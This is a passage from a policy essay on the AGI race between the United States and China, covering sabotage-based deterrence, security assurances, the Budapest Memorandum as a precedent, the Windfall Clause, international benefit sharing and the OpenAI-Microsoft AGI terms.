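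3. If so, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war (about 60 percent).

Multiplying these probabilities gives about a 25 percent chance that the threat of attack slows AI down. The same figures imply roughly a 17 percent chance that China attacks and the United States does not back down, which is the outcome to fear. That isn't quite the probability of war, because Delaney counts hacking and deniable sabotage as attacks. He also treats the premises as largely independent, although he grants that China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to escalate.

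China might also have a better option than attacking. Mueller suggests that it could let American companies do the expensive pioneering and copy the results, hoping to put AGI to better use. An attack would then destroy the research it hoped to steal. Delaney makes a similar point but adds that China has fewer AI chips, so it might fall behind even with the same models.

Most of this disagreement is about what leaders will believe. Early in 2026, Mazarr wrote in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither side seemed to expect a sudden decisive shift. That is reassuring about the period he describes, but less so once an American president says, as Trump did that September, that whoever wins superintelligence wins. Mueller advises leading states not to oversell what AGI will do for their armies, but AI companies that need investors have a strong incentive to oversell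 it.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want to use the threat of attack to create stability, under an arrangement they call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). Each great power would monitor its rivals' AI projects and be ready to sabotage any that threatened its survival. It would start with mild interference, such as degrading a training run, and escalate to physical attacks if the rival persisted. No state should then make a bid for dominance, because it would fail.

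The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other could still destroy it in return. But in MAIM, a state attacks before its rival has done any harm. The main trigger is what Hendrycks and Khoja call an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without people.

Critics doubt that such a threat would be clear or believable enough. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, notes that AI development has no line as obvious as a nuclear attack. The leading state could add a few chips each month without ever giving its rival an obvious moment to act. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* finds that the proposal does not yet meet the established conditions for deterrence. Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.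 He also fears a "hair-trigger" balance in which each government watches the other's laboratories with near paranoia.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence often works without precise red lines. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. They also say that the race creates the tension, and that states will threaten sabotage whether or not anyone names the practice. This second reply is persuasive about covert operations, which already happen, but less so about missile strikes, which governments would have to plan for and threaten in advance.

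The laggard fears that its rival will gain a decisive strategic advantage and use it. Sabotage under MAIM makes the rival less likely to gain that advantage, while an assurance makes it less likely to use it. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that assurances would help much, and say that Russia would not be reassured by an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully. Patell and Guest object that this ignores the possibility of building trust deliberately.

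MAIM also needs assurances. A country threatened with sabotage unless it stops a project has reason to stop only if stopping will make it safe. If the United States halted its most advanced work and China raced ahead, or attacked anyway, the United States would gain nothing by complying. Delaney thinks that if China were worried enough to attack, it would probably also accept limits on its own AI, which would make it much easier to win domestic support for an American halt.

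The two approaches conflict over data centres. MAIM requires them to stay exposed, so that rivals can reach them and need not panic. Mazarr would hide, disperse and harden them, so that nobody is tempted to strike. He combines this with formal pledges by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI programmes, better intelligence, and enough investment to keep either side from falling far behind. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, also favour resilience, together with ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. In the example above, hardening that cut an attack's chance of success from certainty to 60 percent raised the threshold for war from 30 to 50 percent. But a leader that makes itself safe from attack also makes its promises harder to enforce. Mueller notes that a state cannot maximise both the protection that deters attack and the vulnerability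 that reassures rivals.

Threatened sabotage is also of limited use for influencing conduct after AGI, because it works only while the laggard can still reach the leader's data centres. It can help enforce an agreement about how fast the leader goes, or push the leader into negotiating, but it gives the laggard no leverage over a winner that already has a DSA.

### What an assurance could contain

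The simplest pledge is to respect the other state's sovereignty. The United States has made this pledge before, in the UN Charter and in the Shanghai Communiqué, its 1972 joint statement with China. The United States would give up little by repeating it for AI, but the two countries disagree about what China's sovereignty covers. Beijing considers Taiwan part of China. An American promise never to use AI against Chinese sovereignty would either leave Taiwan out, which would disappoint Beijing, or include it, which would alarm Taiwan.

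A pledge of no first strike would be more specific. Patell and Guest use "first strike" to mean any surprise attack, nuclear or not, meant to stop the victim from hitting back. The American government could put such a policy in a presidential memorandum or in the military's standing rules of engagement, but a later president could cancel either with a signature.

The leader could also promise to leave its rival's nuclear deterrent intact. If Fearon is right that AGI will not make nuclear-armed countries safe to invade, this promise would protect something the laggard keeps anyway. It might still calm a government that isn't sure he is right. A 1990 joint statement by the United States and the Soviet Union, which gave priority to weapons that could survive a first strike, is a precedent. But the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, which kept both countries vulnerable, ended in 2002, when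 the United States withdrew, saying that it needed protection from terrorists and smaller hostile states. A country with AGI could easily give the same reason.

Governments seem most willing to pledge that humans will control the use of force. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Such control would reduce the risk that a faulty system starts a war, which both sides want to avoid. It would not reassure a laggard that fears deliberate conquest, because people can order that too.

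Finally, the leader could promise notice before it deploys a much more capable system. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1988 to warn each other at least a day before test launches of long-range missiles, so that neither would mistake a test for an attack. Notice of a new AI system would prevent some panics but might cause others. A laggard that learns the leader will have AGI in six months would know how long it has to attack first. Notice is therefore safer if the laggard already has some guarantee about what will happen after deployment.

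### What the United States could do now

Patell and Guest suggest several measures that need no technical breakthrough. None would be enough alone, but they think a combination might be. In the example, if the laggard puts the chance of a DSA at 50 percent and the chance that the rival gets it at 80 percent, the measures only have to lower the expected chance of misuse from 90 percent to below 75 percent.

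Regular diplomatic talks let the United States find out whether anyone believes its assurances and whether a rival is considering an attack. Officials can also use them to point out what the rival stands to gain, for example from faster medical research. But the assurances are still cheap talk, and the United States might not discover that they had failed until an attack began.

The United States could also have developers write respect for other countries' sovereignty into their model specifications, the documents that set out how a model should behave and that developers train it to follow. The aim would be for models to refuse to help plan a conquest. This would be valuable if it worked reliably, because a president who wanted to conquer another country would then need models as well as people to comply. A related proposal would train AI to obey treaties directly.

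Training models to refuse does not yet work reliably, and users regularly get models to do things they were trained to refuse. Anyone with access to a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, can cheaply remove its refusals, and the American government would presumably have such access. A rival would have to check every known system and rule out secret ones. A model that refuses to plan an invasion might still help with general research in physics or materials that somebody else turns into weapons. Patell and Guest add that each generation of AI helps to build the next, so a guarantee about today's models gives little assurance unless it also holds for the models they help to build.

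Two proposals concern Special Access Programs, which protect the secrecy of the Pentagon's most sensitive weapons. The defence secretary can waive the normal reporting rules for such a programme, so that only a few senior members and staff of the congressional defence and intelligence committees hear about it. Congress could forbid these waivers for weapons that AI helped to design, and the Pentagon could declare that it would use such weapons only in response to aggression. Both steps might reassure a rival that more Americans would know about a dangerous weapon and could object to it. But new rules for AI superweapons could also lead the rival to think that the United States expects to have some soon.

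The last group of measures would give Congress more say over the use of force. Under the War Powers Resolution, a president who sends forces into hostilities must tell Congress within 48 hours and normally stop after 60 days unless Congress approves. Presidents have found ways around this. The Obama administration argued that its 2011 air campaign in Libya did not amount to "hostilities." For covert action, a president can limit notice to eight congressional leaders and in some cases delay even that.

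A law requiring consultation before any first strike would make it harder for one person to decide to exploit a DSA. If Congress blocked one attempt in three, the chance of misuse in the example would fall from 90 to 60 percent and the overall risk from 36 to 24 percent, which is enough to avert the war. Such a law would be hard to draft. A 2014 bill covered combat operations that involve members of the armed forces and last more than a week, but a first strike by AI-enabled weapons might involve no soldiers and last only hours. Congress did not pass that bill or similar ones in 2021 and 2023.

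War powers reform looks like the most promising of these measures because it changes who must agree before the United States attacks, and foreigners can read the law themselves. But it still depends on Congress refusing to approve an attack, and members of Congress answer to the same voters who might not mind a broken promise to an adversary.

Delaney has a different reason for hope about American intentions. With a decisive strategic advantage, the United States would almost certainly win a war against China, but it might have to divert resources from its own very fast growth, lose a large trading partner and accept some risk to its cities if a few Chinese missiles survived. It might therefore decide not to subjugate China even if it could. Delaney thinks promises could help only slightly, since other countries could no longer put pressure on the winner.

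### An agreement before deployment

The measures above are unilateral. Rivals could instead negotiate an agreement shortly before one of them deploys AGI. Suppose a government has strong evidence that its rival will be able to deploy AGI within two years. It can accept this, threaten the rival or try to negotiate terms.

Great powers have sometimes accepted a loss of power. Britain let the United States overtake it without a fight, and the Soviet Union dissolved without a major war. But a great power would probably not accept a rival having AGI if it thought its own independence was at stake. Threats can start with sanctions and move on to sabotage, but they often only delay a determined state, and each failure creates pressure to try something harsher. An agreement may therefore be the least bad choice.

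The agreement would need two main clauses. In the first, the leader would promise not to deploy the system until it could show that the system was safe and would do what its operators intended. This should be acceptable to both sides, since nobody gains from an AI that escapes everyone's control, but they would still have to agree on what counts as proof. The second clause would settle what the leader may use the system for.

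Some uses would be easy to allow, such as medical research and clean energy, and some would be easy to forbid, such as imposing one country's ideology on everybody else. Others would be harder to decide on. Research in fundamental physics could produce new sources of energy or new weapons. Even preventing global catastrophes might be controversial, because it could involve surveillance inside other countries. The parties would have a few months to settle some questions that many philosophers would prefer to leave for centuries.

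This agreement would have an advantage over an early one because both governments would understand what they were negotiating over. It would also run into the timing problem in Forethought's model, because a leader two years from AGI may be nearly sure of winning and have little to gain from a deal. The laggard could still offer not to attack. That would give it leverage, but the two governments would be negotiating under an implied threat of war, with little time to build any means of checking compliance.

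### The Budapest Memorandum

Ukraine is the best-known modern case of a state that gave up some of its power in return for security assurances. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads remained on Ukrainian territory, the third-largest arsenal in the world. Russia still controlled the launch codes, but Ukraine had the weapons and might in time have learned to use them. Ukraine agreed to send them to Russia and to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a state without nuclear weapons.

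In return for Ukraine giving up the nuclear weapons on its territory, Russia, the United States and Britain promised in the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994 to respect its independence and existing borders, not to use force against it except in self-defence, and not to use economic pressure to subordinate it to their own interests. They also promised to ask the UN Security Council to help if anyone attacked or threatened Ukraine with nuclear weapons, and to consult if questions arose about these commitments. The last warheads left Ukraine in 1996.

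Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. When Ukraine called for consultations in March 2014, American and British ministers met their Ukrainian counterpart in Paris, but Russia's foreign minister did not join them. President Putin suggested that the revolution in Kyiv had produced a new state, with which Russia had signed no binding agreements. Russia also used its veto as a permanent member of the Security Council to block resolutions against it.

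The United States and Britain imposed sanctions and later sent large quantities of weapons, but they had never promised to fight. American negotiators had insisted on the word "assurances" because "guarantees" might have implied a military commitment like NATO's. Belarus had received the same assurances, and in 2013 the American embassy there said that Belarus's memorandum was not legally binding.

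This looks very bad for promises about conduct after AGI. A weaker state gave up its leverage first in return for a pledge about later behaviour. The memorandum set no penalty for breaking that pledge, and the state's strongest neighbour broke it when doing so looked advantageous. Putin's argument also shows how easily a state can claim that circumstances have changed, and AGI would make that claim much more plausible than the revolution in Kyiv did.

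The comparison is imperfect in ways that matter. Russia was already far stronger than Ukraine in 1994, so a sudden shift of power doesn't explain the breach. What changed was mainly Russia's government and its aims, which makes this a better example of a type shift than of a power shift. The promise lasted for 19 years, and Russia has not invaded Belarus or Kazakhstan, which gave up their warheads on similar terms. A laggard that expects to catch up in five years may need a promise to hold only that long. (With the 10 percent yearly chance of a type shift in the earlier example, the chance over 19 years is about 86 percent.)

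China would also be in a stronger position than Ukraine was. Nobody is asking it to hand over its nuclear weapons, and an assurance from the United States would supplement them. But any government that has watched Ukraine since 2014 will be reluctant to give up anything it could defend itself with, including an AI programme, in exchange for a written assurance. Ukraine did keep the power-reactor fuel it received as part of the wider disarmament deal, but that fuel had already been delivered, whereas respect for its borders depended on Moscow's continuing goodwill.

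### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

In September 2026, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. If an AI system caused a large cyberattack by accident, the government responsible could use it to say so before the other concluded that a war had started. The channel would also be a natural place to give notice before deployment, though neither government has promised to use it that way.

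Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. None of the written statements released after the talks included that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

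This agreement is weaker in one respect than the 2024 understanding about nuclear weapons, which was narrower but appeared in the White House's written account. Each side can remember a spoken agreement differently. The word "involved" could mean that an officer chooses every target, or that somebody approved the whole operation a week earlier. Neither government has said how the other could check, and checking would be hard because an operator can often remove the human from a weapon's decisions by changing its software.

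The understanding also omits most of the assurances that a country afraid of its rival's lead would want. Neither leader promised to respect the other's sovereignty if his own country won the race, to refrain from a first strike or to leave the other's AI programme alone. Still, their talks about human control give the two governments somewhere to raise these subjects, which they did not have a year earlier.

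### Chinese views of American assurances

Chinese officials have said little in public about how they would view a promise from a United States that had AGI, so most of the evidence is indirect. According to Mazarr, most reports on official Chinese thinking agree that Chinese experts do not think China is approaching a moment of great strategic disadvantage. They expect a more gradual contest, in which spreading AI through the economy matters as much as having the best model. Delaney adds that influential people in China are more sceptical than their American counterparts that large language models will lead to superintelligence. Both observations suggest that Beijing puts a fairly low probability on a decisive American advantage. While that remains so, an assurance would not need to be very strong, but Beijing would also see little reason to make concessions in return for one.

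China's nuclear policy gives some idea of which assurances it would value. It has promised since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, and has repeatedly asked the other nuclear powers to promise the same, which the United States has not done. Beijing evidently thinks such a declaration from a stronger country is worth having, even though nobody can verify it. *The Manhattan Trap* notes that Chinese strategists also write about "asymmetric strategic stability", in which a weaker nuclear power is safe as long as each side remains vulnerable to the other. The paper also notes that China's recent nuclear build-up has made some observers doubt its no-first-use pledge.

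If this carries over to AI, Beijing would probably welcome an American promise of restraint but keep building missiles. It would value terms that protect its ability to retaliate more than statements about American intentions. American rhetoric gives it reason for caution. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in 2024 of a coalition of democracies using AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and perhaps an "eternal 1991", the year the Soviet Union collapsed. Mueller warns that foreign audiences can almost always find words or actions that confirm what they already suspect, and a Chinese official who doubts American assurances could point to statements like Amodei's.

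## Dividing the economic gains

A government that expects to survive its rival's victory will still want to know what resources it will have afterwards. The winner could share its profits, the use of its AI models, its computing power or control over any of these. The parties could also agree to divide resources that nobody owns yet, such as territory in space. They can do so without giving up anything they have now, but if only the winner can reach those resources, it may ignore the agreement.

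Who should receive a share of the gains depends on what the sharing is for. A payment meant to slow a race has to go to whoever loses it. Helping people who have lost their jobs to AI requires paying the public, and most of the world's people live in countries that aren't racing. A fund for the world's poor could do enormous good without giving a losing government any reason to slow down.

Before AGI, a promise to share the gains has a low expected cost for each company, because nobody knows yet who will have to pay, and any given company will probably never make the fortune it is promising to share.

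### A promise to give away extreme profits

The most detailed proposal for companies is *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020). It measures a company's annual profits against gross world product, the combined output of all countries, and suggests counting profits above about 1 percent of that output as a windfall. The share that a signatory must give away rises in brackets, like income tax rates.

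The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) projects world output of about $126.3 trillion for 2026, which gives these brackets in dollars:

| Pre-tax profit as a share of world output | Profit at 2026 output | Share of profit in this bracket that the company gives away |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Up to $126 billion | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | $126 billion to $1.26 trillion | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | $1.26 trillion to $12.6 trillion | 20% |
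| Above 10% | Above $12.6 trillion | 50% |

Suppose a company makes a $3 trillion profit this year. It owes nothing on the first $126 billion, 1 percent of the next $1,137 billion ($11.4 billion), and 20 percent of the remaining $1,737 billion ($347.4 billion). The total is about $359 billion, or 12 percent of its profit. O'Keefe and colleagues found no company in history that had reached the 20 percent bracket. In 2018 only Saudi Aramco had reached the 1 percent bracket.

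The illustrative brackets apply to each company separately, so the total payment depends on how many companies share the profits. One company with profits of 2.7 percent of world output would owe about $441 billion. Three companies with 0.9 percent each would owe about $30 billion between them, although the public would have lost just as many jobs. Growth in world output also reduces the payment. If AI tripled world output, the company with $3 trillion in profits would drop into the 1 percent bracket and owe about $26 billion.

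The clause would be a contract between the company and a "distributor", an organisation that receives the money and spends it for the public good. The distributor would make promises in return, such as publicising the gift, because courts enforce an exchange of promises more readily than a one-sided promise to give. American courts have also traditionally been willing to enforce promises to charities. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open how the distributor would divide the money, including whether each country or each person should get an equal share.

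A windfall clause is a weak way to slow a race. In the race model of *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, signatories compete for a smaller prize because the winner gives part of it to good causes, but the loser still gets nothing. Giving away 12 percent of the prize narrows the gap between winning and losing by 12 percent, whereas paying the same money to the loser would narrow it by 24 percent.

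### Why a company might sign

A company that signs the Windfall Clause gets some goodwill immediately and probably never has to pay. O'Keefe and colleagues expect the clause to help with recruiting, since many AI researchers care about what their employer does. They cite a study in which firms with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38 percent lower wages than firms with a poor one. Signing might also make governments less inclined to tax the company heavily.

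The cost estimate is for a hypothetical company that, in 2019, has a 1 percent chance of owing $488 billion every year from 2060. With payments discounted at 10 percent a year, the promise costs about $650 million in 2019, roughly one and a half times what the largest corporate donor gave in 2015.

That estimate depends heavily on how soon the windfall comes. If payments started in five years and the company had a 10 percent chance of owing them, the same formula would give a cost of $288 billion. A company near AGI would need to value goodwill very highly to sign at that price.

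Corporate law has a similar effect. Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where directors must act in the company's interest and may give away only "reasonable" amounts. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a court should judge the clause by its expected cost on the day of signing, as it would judge stock options. Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg options in 2005, when the company was worth very little by today's standards, which eventually brought him more than $5.3 billion before tax. A court would probably accept this argument for a promise that costs $650 million, but it might not for one that costs $288 billion. Directors may therefore lose the legal power to sign at about the time the promise becomes large enough to matter.

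There is also a selection problem, which O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge. A company gives up less by signing if it is less likely to make a windfall, so the companies most willing to sign will tend to be those that never have to pay.

### Whether the company would pay

A company could try to book its profits in a subsidiary that hasn't signed, as many companies do to avoid tax. The drafters can deal with this by binding the parent company and counting the whole group's profits. The company also couldn't lawfully pay the money out as dividends first, because it would have to set aside what it owed the distributor.

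Selling the technology is harder to prevent. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that the sale price would itself count as profit, so a sale would save the company nothing. That is right once everyone knows what the technology is worth. But suppose an unfinished system has a 10 percent chance of earning $10 trillion in one year and otherwise earns nothing. If the company keeps the system, it will owe about $176 billion on average. If it sells the system for $1 trillion, it stays below the 20 percent bracket and owes less than $9 billion. Because the rates rise with profit, a company can owe less by selling before the windfall arrives.

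The AI safety researcher Jan Leike raised a more general problem in 2020, in a critique published as *Jan Leike on the Windfall Clause*. He reasoned that a company with annual profits of $11 trillion could sensibly spend up to $10 trillion on lawyers to escape the clause for a year. With the illustrative brackets, the limit is lower, because the company would owe only about $2 trillion at today's world output. But somebody has to draft the clause now, on an ordinary budget, and if the drafters had $10 million, the company could still outspend them by about 200,000 to one.

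Leike looked for precedents and found no close ones. In the "McLibel" case, two activists with about £30,000 defended themselves for years against McDonald's, which reportedly spent several million dollars, still less than 1,000 times what they had. The activists lost, although the judge upheld some of their claims.

A reply posted under the critique argues that once excellent lawyers have made the best arguments, more legal spending adds little. This seems right in court, but a company with trillions to spend could also try to change the law. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest making the company pay the distributor's legal fees and share any AI that would give it an advantage in litigation. They grant that no contract can guarantee that the rule of law will survive such a concentration of wealth.

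Even an honest court might not help much if a company breaks the contract before the windfall arrives, for example by licensing its unfinished technology to a buyer that never signed. According to *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, a law student's analysis of English law, the distributor could sue for damages, but courts ignore losses that are only "remote speculation", and a judge may see a company's chance of earning more than 1 percent of world output that way. The court could instead order the company to do what it promised, but it won't if the distributor promised nothing in return, or if the order would force the company to break a contract with a buyer who acted in good faith.

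Breaking the contract may then cost the company less than honoring it. If it owes $359 billion and has a 40 percent chance of losing in court, it would pay about $144 billion on average, plus legal fees.

The analysis suggests several repairs. The contract could let a panel of AI experts set the damages, but the company would want sceptics on the panel. The parties could also state in the contract that a windfall is not remote speculation, but a court might strike this out as an excessive penalty. Promising shares instead of cash would be better, because English courts treat some shares as irreplaceable and are more likely to order a company to hand them over. Giving the distributor the shares at the start would be better still, because it would not have to sue for them.

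### Seizure, and wealth without power

The company's home government could take the money before the clause distributes it. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that a private contract cannot override taxes, and they would let a well-designed global tax replace the clause. They worry more about a national tax, because the taxing country would spend most of the money on its own citizens.

They also argue that signing makes the home government less likely to nationalise the company, because countries that expect a share of the profits would object. Those objections might restrain a government that wants money, but they would do little to restrain one that thinks the company's AI will decide who dominates the world. Other countries have most reason to fear the second kind of government.

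Governments may refuse a gift for their own reasons. During the development of the atomic bomb, the mining company Union Minière made huge profits from uranium in the Belgian Congo. In 1946, worried about criticism and nationalisation, it offered the colonial government a large cheque for social welfare. The governor turned it down because he didn't want people to notice how large the profits were.

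The clause also does not change who controls AI. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge this, and they would give no votes to any shares the distributor holds. Workers today can strike if a powerful company treats them badly, and governments need their taxes. People who had lost their jobs to AI and lived on windfall payments would have neither kind of leverage. They would depend on a company that might be more powerful than any court that could order it to pay.

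### Three ways to share between countries

States can offer more than money. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes three ways to share the benefits of AI: sharing the resources that go into it, access to finished systems, and the proceeds.

| Route | Examples | Can the giver take it back? | Main drawback |
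|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | Chips, data, training methods, skilled staff | Rarely, once delivered | The recipient can use them to race |
| Access | Apps, paid connections to a model, open models | Easily, unless the model is open | Dependence on the giver, or misuse |
| Proceeds | Cash, company shares, a development fund | Easily for yearly payments, less so for shares | Voters in the giving country may object |

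Resources give a country the most independence, because it can use them to build AI that suits its own needs. They are also the most dangerous to share with a competitor. Dennis and colleagues cite modelling that suggests sharing technology can make a race worse. A competitor that is too far behind to win may not race until someone helps it catch up.

Companies already sell access cheaply, which may make a special programme unnecessary, but the countries most worried about losing the race may be unable to buy it. In January 2025, people in China and Russia could not officially use ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude. A leader can also adjust access, for instance by offering older models, limiting them to medicine, slowing them down or monitoring every request. These controls make it safer for the leader to share access, but they also mean that other countries can rely on it less.

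Money carries the least security risk, and it goes furthest in poor countries. Nearly 700 million people live in extreme poverty, and the $359 billion payment in the earlier example would give each of them more than $500 a year. Dennis and colleagues warn, however, that a country that plans around such benefits may be more vulnerable than before if the giver withdraws them. The giver could also threaten to withdraw them to win concessions on other matters.

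Governments have so far pledged tiny amounts by comparison. The American government's Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI promised $100 million for developing countries. China's Global AI Governance Initiative also promises shared benefits, including help with AI infrastructure. Both governments use such offers to win allies. This gives them a motive to keep paying only while they are competing, because a country that had won the race would no longer need to outbid anyone.

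### Sharing benefits or sharing power

Benefit sharing gives others income or services without greatly changing who is stronger. Power sharing gives them capabilities or rights of control that the giver cannot take back. The two can overlap, because recipients can buy chips and weapons with a large enough gift of money that the giver cannot reclaim.

In the logarithmic model of the race between two great powers, a small share that the laggard expects to keep can do more to persuade it to stop than a large share it doubts it will get. Suppose the leader promises half of the 10,000 units and the laggard thinks there is a 60 percent chance of receiving them. If the leader breaks its word, the laggard gets 1 unit. The promise then has an expected utility of 2.2, slightly better than the 2.0 from racing at even odds. A tenth of the total that the laggard is 90 percent sure of keeping has an expected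 utility of 2.7. If the laggard's confidence in the promise of half fell below 54 percent, it would rather race.

This suggests sharing power with rivals and benefits with everyone else. A country with no realistic prospect of building AGI gives up little by staying out of the race, so money or access may well satisfy it. China would give up a leading AI programme, and payments that Washington could stop at any time would not replace it. China would want things it could keep, such as computing power on its own soil, better defences or a veto over the most dangerous uses of AI.

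If the leader gives a rival benefits such as computing power or missile defences in return for a promise to stop racing, the rival can often use them to compete. It could train its own models on the computing power, and even good missile defences would make it safer for the rival to strike first. The leader would also be strengthening a government it distrusts, and that government might break its promise.

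The least demanding form of power sharing may be to let the laggard keep the AI capacity it already has. China could halt its most advanced AI work but keep its data centres and researchers, and restart if the United States stopped delivering its side of the deal. Neither country would have to transfer any technology. This protects the laggard only while it can still catch up, so the leader would have to hand over something more durable before pulling too far ahead.

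### Chips for Peace

Sharing the benefits of AI can also reward countries for accepting safety rules. O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, models his proposal on President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations. Eisenhower used America's lead in nuclear technology to offer help with its peaceful uses while trying to limit its dangers. O'Keefe wants the United States and its democratic allies to do something similar with AI. They would regulate AI development at home and keep the most dangerous systems from spreading. They would also share the benefits, partly to make up for the burden of regulation.

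This bargain gives the leader a continuing reason to keep its word, at least until it can police the world's AI by itself. A one-off promise to share the winnings does not. The leader needs the members' help because a dangerous system built anywhere could harm it too, and if it stopped paying, members could stop enforcing the rules.

The plan's incentives to join are strongest for the countries that matter least to the race. A state without an AI industry should be glad to join because it loses almost nothing by accepting the rules, but one with a strong industry gives up much more and will want more in return. O'Keefe designed the plan for American allies, which leaves out China, the country whose restraint would matter most. China might see a club of American allies sharing chips and models as another reason to speed up its own AI development.

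Dennis and colleagues say that if the United States became extremely dominant in AI, it might conditionally share some gains with competitors to reassure them that their basic economic and security interests were safe. They expect this to be politically much harder than sharing with friends.

### OpenAI's profit cap and what replaced it

OpenAI's cap on profits worked somewhat like a windfall clause, except that its threshold depended on how much investors had put in, not on the size of the world economy. Microsoft initially invested $1 billion in 2019, and its returns were capped at 100 times that sum, so it could have earned at most $100 billion on that investment. Anything above the investors' caps would have gone to the nonprofit.

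The nonprofit foundation now holds about a quarter of OpenAI's stock. Whether this leaves the public better off than the earlier caps on investors' returns would have depends on how rich OpenAI becomes. Suppose the caps had added up to $1 trillion and investors would have received everything up to that amount.

| Total that OpenAI eventually pays out | Nonprofit's share under the cap | Nonprofit's share with a quarter of the stock |
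|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | Nothing | $250 billion |
| $1.33 trillion | $333 billion | $333 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.25 trillion |
| $20 trillion | $19 trillion | $5 trillion |

The foundation is better off if OpenAI becomes merely a very successful company. It loses most of the money in the outcome that the cap was for, in which AGI makes the company richer than any before it. (The last column is also generous, because the foundation's fraction shrinks if OpenAI issues new shares to others.)

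Still, a quarter of the stock may be worth more than the cap was. The foundation owns its shares now and gains from them at any level of success. The cap was a promise about the distant future, and investors had more reason to remove it as a huge fortune became more plausible.

### The clause that turned on AGI

Under the AGI clause, Microsoft stood to lose OpenAI's technology once AGI was declared. Before October 2025, The Decoder notes, OpenAI alone decided whether AGI had arrived. The clause gave both companies a reason to be dishonest, because OpenAI would gain from declaring AGI early and Microsoft would gain from denying it for as long as possible.

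OpenAI and Microsoft rewrote these terms twice within six months. Under the October 2025 agreement, as Microsoft (2025) describes it, OpenAI would pay Microsoft a share of its revenue until an expert panel verified AGI. Microsoft could also pursue AGI alone or with other partners. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before AGI was declared, the contract limited its computing power, although the limits were far above what the leading models of the time needed.

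On February 27, 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement (quoted by Willison) that the definition of AGI and the process for recognising it had not changed. On April 27, OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether AGI has arrived | An independent expert panel | The payments no longer depend on it |
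| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | A share of revenue until the panel verifies AGI | The same percentage through 2030, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's payments to OpenAI | A share of some revenue | None |
| Microsoft's use of OpenAI's models | Exclusive in part | Non-exclusive, through 2032 |
| Microsoft's access to secret research methods | Until AGI or 2030 | OpenAI is winding down transfers |

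The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026) reports that the percentage is 20 and quotes a person familiar with Microsoft's position: "We gave up exclusivity in return for certainty." Neither company has disclosed the size of the cap. As far as public documents show, these terms still applied in late 2026.

Prior (2026) reports in the Foreign Policy Journal that Microsoft's annual filing shows $24.1 billion in revenue from its arrangements with OpenAI in the year to June 2026, including the revenue share. At the end of June, OpenAI still owed Microsoft $6 billion. So companies can make and keep large promises about future income when that income is ordinary and arrives within a few years.

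Microsoft and OpenAI could not accept the part about AGI. It would have moved an enormous sum from one company to the other on a single day, based on a question that experts answer differently. The companies replaced it with dates and a cap, which accountants can check. The windfall clause can also be checked, because it depends on profits and world output and nobody has to decide what counts as AGI. But if AGI multiplied OpenAI's revenue before 2030, its payments to Microsoft would soon reach the cap and stop. Microsoft would then share in the gains mainly through its stake in OpenAI, which the Irish Times puts at $135 billion.

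### Private deals over future wealth

Individuals could make similar bargains. Suppose two people work for competing AI companies and each owns shares that will be worth either $10 billion or nothing. If exactly one company will succeed, they can insure each other by agreeing that whoever gets rich will give the other person half. Each would then be sure of $5 billion. An employee could also sell some of their shares to a philanthropist who cares only about the average amount of good the money will do. The employee would probably accept a certain payment much smaller than the shares' average payoff, so both would gain.

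Charitable promises of this kind already exist. The Founders Pledge binds technology entrepreneurs to donate a percentage of what they receive when they sell their shares. The Giving Pledge, in which billionaires promise to give away more than half their wealth, is not binding.

The law only weakly supports such deals before the wealth exists, because people can generally promise to transfer future wealth but cannot transfer it yet. If the richer employee refused to pay after the shares had made $10 billion, the other party could sue for a definite sum. If the employee broke the agreement earlier, for example by giving the shares to a relative, a court would have to estimate what the promise had been worth, and might award nothing if it considered the fortune too speculative. The remedies analysis also implies that a promise given in return for nothing is harder to enforce, so the philanthropist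 should pay something of real value at the start.

The two employees could avoid most of this by swapping half of their shares now. Each would own part of both companies, and neither would have to trust the other or a court. But privately held companies often restrict such swaps, and rival AI labs may not want each other's staff as shareholders. The swap also covers only wealth that comes through those shares. If the winner's fortune came from a new company, or from land in space that nobody can yet buy, the other employee would still have to rely on the winner's promise to share it.

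## Devices for making the terms hold

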